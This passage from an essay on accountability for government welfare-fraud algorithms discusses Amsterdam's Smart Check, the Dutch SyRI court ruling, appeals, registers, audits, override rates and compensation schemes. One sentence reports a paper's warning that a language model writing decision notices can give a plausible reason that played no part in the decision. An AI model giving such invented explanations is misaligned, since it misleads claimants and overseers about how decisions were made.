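An agency that rejects a model must also choose what replaces it. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Green notes that an agency can reject an algorithm without keeping the old process. But in his table, he assigns the decision to people whenever the algorithm is doubtful, without considering whether people are any better.

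That question can't be answered for Amsterdam from the pilot, because accounts of it conflict. The Pulitzer Center reports that an employee reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city had nothing to compare it with.

### Letting the claimant answer

Contestation is a classified person's challenge to a decision or to the system behind it. It starts with telling the hospital worker why her money had stopped, which Green's procedure would not do. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron made the classic case for contestation in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Due process is the constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something such as a benefit. Citron argued that automated systems often gave people neither. In Colorado, programmers had put more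 than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software, and so made policy that no legislator had approved.

Citron wanted software to record the rules behind each decision, and officials who hear appeals to explain how far they relied on the software. She also wanted agencies to test their systems and publish the code. With a proper notice, the hospital worker would learn that the agency suspected her because her wages had doubled in March, and she could send in her shift rota.

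Language models make it much easier to write notices that explain individual decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives a specimen letter that tells a disability claimant which finding led to the refusal and what evidence could change it. The paper also warns that a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, which the claimant would then spend weeks disproving.

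A good notice helps only people who act on it. The health research organisation KFF found that Americans insured through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, although insurers reversed over 40% of the refusals that were appealed. Cigna expected people to appeal 5% of its batch refusals. If 5% of the imaginary agency's 4,000 wrongly flagged claimants appealed and all of them won, 200 people would get their money back and 3,800 would not. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right. A high number of appeals doesn't prove that the process is fair either. South Africans filed millions of appeals over their grant but could not submit new evidence.

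Because so few people appeal, who has the burden of proof matters a great deal. In Michigan and Australia, the state treated silence as proof of the accusation. If the imaginary agency had to prove its suspicion before it stopped a payment, the 3,800 who never appeal would normally keep their money. So would some of the 1,000 who really were paid wrongly, when proof was hard to find. The agency could limit that loss by paying people while it investigates and recovering the money later, though not all of it.

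Appeals are weakest at correcting a mistake for everyone it affects, as Robodebt showed. A legislature could address this by requiring an agency that loses several appeals on the same point to find and reopen every similar case.

### Taking the whole system to court

Dutch campaigners challenged a system directly in court, without waiting for individual appeals. The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a legal instrument, to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020) records that five organisations and two individuals brought the case. One of the organisations was the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a national council that represents benefit claimants.

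On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, shows that the court reviewed the legislation itself, so the claimants did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. That would have been difficult because the model was secret.

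The court accepted that looking for fraud met a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, but found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. It also held that a government introducing new technology has a special responsibility to strike that balance. In the legal commentary *O&A 2020/28*, Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) report that the legislation fell short on three data protection principles: transparency, using data only for a stated purpose, and using no more than necessary.

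The court could not tell whether SyRI discriminated, and it held the lack of information against the government. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) reports that the court criticised a "serious lack of transparency" and said that, without more information, targeting poor neighbourhoods might amount to discrimination by income or migrant background. In other cases, secrecy usually helps the institution, because an outsider can't prove that a hidden model is unfair.

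The ruling had immediate effect for everyone because the court declared the legislation non-binding (Dommering 2020, *NJ 2020/386*). No series of successful appeals could have done that so quickly. But a ruling on legislation doesn't identify or compensate the people a system has wrongly flagged. It also leaves a government free to try again with a better law, and other authorities free to build their own systems. Amsterdam, for example, was testing Smart Check on live applications three years later. Bringing such a case also takes organisations with lawyers, money and enough information to know there is something to challenge.

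### Registers and audits

Algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use, are meant to supply some of that information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an entry in a Dutch city's register reveals. The entry describes Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. The eight participants were four city employees, two ombudsman staff and two people from civil society organisations, with no claimants among them.

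Six of the participants added what they knew to a map of the system. The researchers then applied a method from industrial safety. They named the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal, worked out who controls and informs whom, and looked for places where a failure could get through.

In one of their scenarios, Avola recommends a refusal because of an out-of-date record, and the caseworker approves it, perhaps because colleagues check whether departures from Avola's advice are justified. The claimant complains, and the city sends the complaint back to the caseworker. If nobody counts complaints, the developer never learns of the fault. The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the city did send complaints back to the responsible caseworker, and it did not track error rates. Its unpublished human rights assessment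 described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The register said only that the city had done an assessment.

Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, is another example of what registers leave out. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still lists the model's advantages, including that it can judge better than staff which applications to investigate, but gives no results from the pilot. According to the entry, before a flagged application could be refused, one employee had to check the flag, another investigate and a third decide.

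Registers may be more useful inside government than outside it. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations took stock of their systems and risks because they had to fill one in. A journalist or ombudsman can also use an entry as a starting point for requesting documents, though few claimants would.

An audit goes further because it tests the system instead of relying on the agency's description. The auditor needs access to cases, an independent way to establish the right answer, a sample of the people the model did not flag, and someone who will act on the findings. Companies can make this difficult by claiming trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026, first published in 2019) therefore argues for stronger whistleblower protection, as well as codes of conduct and published impact statements. Insiders often know about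 problems first, as the lawyer at the Dutch tax authority did, but their warnings do little good if nobody outside the organization hears them.

### What an override rate hides

Agencies can easily count how often reviewers override the software. Green suggests tracking overrides to look for racial disparities, and Caputo would investigate officials who never override, or who approve cases too fast to have read them. Both uses are sensible, but an agency runs into difficulty when it treats the override rate as a measure of how well its reviewers work.

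Let w be the share of flags that are wrong, and let a and b again be the shares of wrong and right flags that a reviewer clears. Then

override rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The agency observes only the left side. At the imaginary agency, where w is 80%, three very different reviewers would have the same override rate.

| Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared | Override rate | Share of remaining flags right |
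|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 26% | 24% |
| 26% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 26% | 14% |

The first reviewer improves the flags, the second does no better than overriding them at random, and the third makes them worse. The override rate can also change when the reviewer doesn't. If a better model flagged 2,000 people, 250 of them wrongly, the first reviewer's override rate would fall from 26% to 12.5%. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the reviewer had become lazy.

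Setting a target for how many flags reviewers override would make things worse, since they could meet it by clearing the easiest files. The agency would learn more by testing reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows. It should also record why they override each flag. If 300 of the reasons mention shift work, the agency has found a fault in how its model handles shift work.

### Software that auditors can inspect

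If the fault is in the model, an agency might do better to pay for good audits than for reviewers who catch little. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision lends some support to this approach, and even under Green's table, a trustworthy algorithm can decide alone when a decision needs little discretion. Caputo gives the fullest account of how the law could support such a system, though he does not want to remove people from every decision.

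In Caputo's account, American agencies have needed more and more expertise since 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways, and outsiders have found their work harder to follow. Courts that could not judge whether a decision was right checked the procedure instead, and agencies responded with more paperwork. A recent revision that changed a single number in an air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Caputo calls government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand its decisions and tell who is responsible for them. He thinks AI could make complex government easier to check, because courts, legislators and citizens could use it to query long records cheaply.

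Benefit decisions suit his argument because they apply fairly fixed criteria to large numbers of people. If one official in a thousand is biased, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change the official. If a court orders an agency to correct its software, the correction applies to every case the software handles. Software is also easier to experiment on. An auditor can run the hospital worker's file again with steady wages, see whether the flag disappears, and then do the same with 10,000 other files. This test is harder to run on an official, who would remember the first file and might behave better while being observed.

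Caputo proposes three changes to American law. First, an agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on, listing the system's purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, every change to it and the name of whoever is responsible. It would also record whether human reviewers ever use their discretion. Second, if an update substantially changed who gets refused or why, the agency would have to announce and explain it, because it would in effect have changed the rule. Third, a court would presume a system was reasonable if the agency had audited it to a set standard. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed.

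Agencies would have their own auditors, with outside checks by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A central office would concentrate on the systems that matter most. Auditing would be a lot of work, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Smart Check is a reason to be careful with the third change. Before the pilot, Amsterdam had tested the model for bias, corrected it, assessed its effect on human rights and trained staff not to trust it too much. A court that followed Caputo's rule would probably have presumed that the model was reasonable, even though the pilot's results turned out to be bad. Caputo could fairly answer that his dossier also requires monitoring, which is how the city discovered the problem. But that means courts should give an agency very little deference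 for an audit done before launch.

Software also spreads mistakes as widely as corrections, so the advantage depends on somebody finding the fault quickly. Under Caputo's presumption, a claimant with no income may have to find a flaw in a technical dossier that professional auditors have approved. Legal aid groups could do it for her if they had the money and the experts.

The cost of auditing is uncertain too. Caputo says that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork. He expects that they won't, since checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it and agencies can reuse an audit across many cases. No government has tried the whole scheme, so his prediction is untested.

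The remedies he lists include cancelling decisions, sending them back to the agency and ordering outside audits, but not damages. Without damages, the hospital worker still pays her own late fee. Liability would also give the agency a reason to flag fewer people wrongly. Take the three thresholds from the first example of the imaginary agency, and suppose that each right flag saves £1,000 and that the agency must pay £500 to everyone it wrongly flags. Ignoring staff costs, the agency's gain or loss would be:

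| Threshold | Right flags | Wrong flags | No compensation | £500 per wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 400 | 600 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| As in the example | 1,000 | 4,000 | £1,000,000 | −£1,000,000 |
| Lower | 1,600 | 18,400 | £1,600,000 | −£7,600,000 |

If the agency had to compensate people it wrongly flagged, only the highest threshold would be worth using, whereas without compensation it saves most by flagging 20,000 people. But the agency would pay only for the wrong flags that someone discovers, which would give it a new reason not to look for them, so an outside auditor would have to estimate the number. Taxpayers would also fund the compensation, and the managers who chose the threshold might not notice the cost.

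Honest audits and generous compensation can remove the need for a person to review every case. People must still be able to appeal to a person, who can hear reasons that nobody thought to include in the software's inputs.

### Refusing to classify

Critics of Smart Check thought the city should not have built it, however good the audits were. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city consulted, said it had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government has the right to judge what people will do from data about what others did. He also pointed out that correcting a bias against migrants in general could leave one against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes.

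In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine *Cursor*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, partly because researchers can establish it only after it has happened. She finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud, and suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

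A ban is easier to enforce than an audit, and several American cities have banned police from using facial recognition or predictive policing. But a ban on software doesn't stop officials from classifying people. A former data scientist on the Smart Check team objected that many of de Zwart's criticisms also applied to the caseworkers who resumed the work.

An agency that wanted to avoid profiling altogether could choose cases at random. Everybody would face the same chance of a check, so shift workers would not be singled out. At a base rate of 2%, however, the imaginary agency would have to review 50,000 claimants to find 1,000 wrong payments, the number its model finds among 5,000. If it kept to 5,000 reviews, it would find about 100. Whether equal treatment justifies this loss of efficiency depends largely on how unpleasant a review is. Random selection might be justified if a review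 is a phone call, but probably not if it is a home visit.

Universal benefits remove the reason for many checks. If the state paid every adult the same amount, the hospital worker's wages would not affect her claim, and the state would not need a model to check them. The main objection is cost. South Africa's grant budget was far too small to pay everyone poor enough to qualify, and paying the rest of the population would cost much more. A government could recover some of that money from richer people through taxes, but then the tax authority would have to assess incomes.

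Even a universal benefit has conditions. British families can claim child benefit whatever they earn, but they have to live in the country. HMRC used travel data to check this and cut off thousands of eligible families. Simpler rules give an agency fewer things to get wrong, but somebody still has to check that claimants exist, live where they say they do and have not claimed twice.

A government that refuses one kind of classification can also consider a more useful one. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but someone it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

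### One wrong flag, six answers

The proposals would treat the hospital worker quite differently.

| Proposal | Who learns of the mistake | Who can correct it for everyone | Who pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Elected politicians, as an error rate, if they ask for live results | Elected politicians, by withdrawing approval | She does, unless they made compensation a condition |
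| Contestation | She does, if the notice gives the real reason | Nobody, unless the ruling covers similar cases | The agency repays her if she appeals and wins, but may not cover the late fee |
| Collective lawsuit | The court learns about the system, but not necessarily about her | The court, by striking down the rules | She does, unless she brings a separate claim |
| Registers and audits | Auditors, as an error rate | The agency, if somebody can make it act | She does |
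| Audited automation with liability | Auditors, and she does if the agency has to tell her | The agency, by correcting the model, or a court that orders it to | The agency, and so taxpayers |
| Refusing to classify | No model flags her, though an official still might | The legislature, by banning the model or dropping the income test | Taxpayers, through larger payments or more undetected fraud |

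Only contestation depends on telling her what happened, and it is also the least able to help the other shift workers. Auditors could discover that the model makes mistakes with irregular wages, but might never learn her name. An agency could connect the two by sending auditors the reason for every successful appeal and having them search for other people affected by the same fault. It would then have to write to those people, including the ones who never complained, and pay them back.
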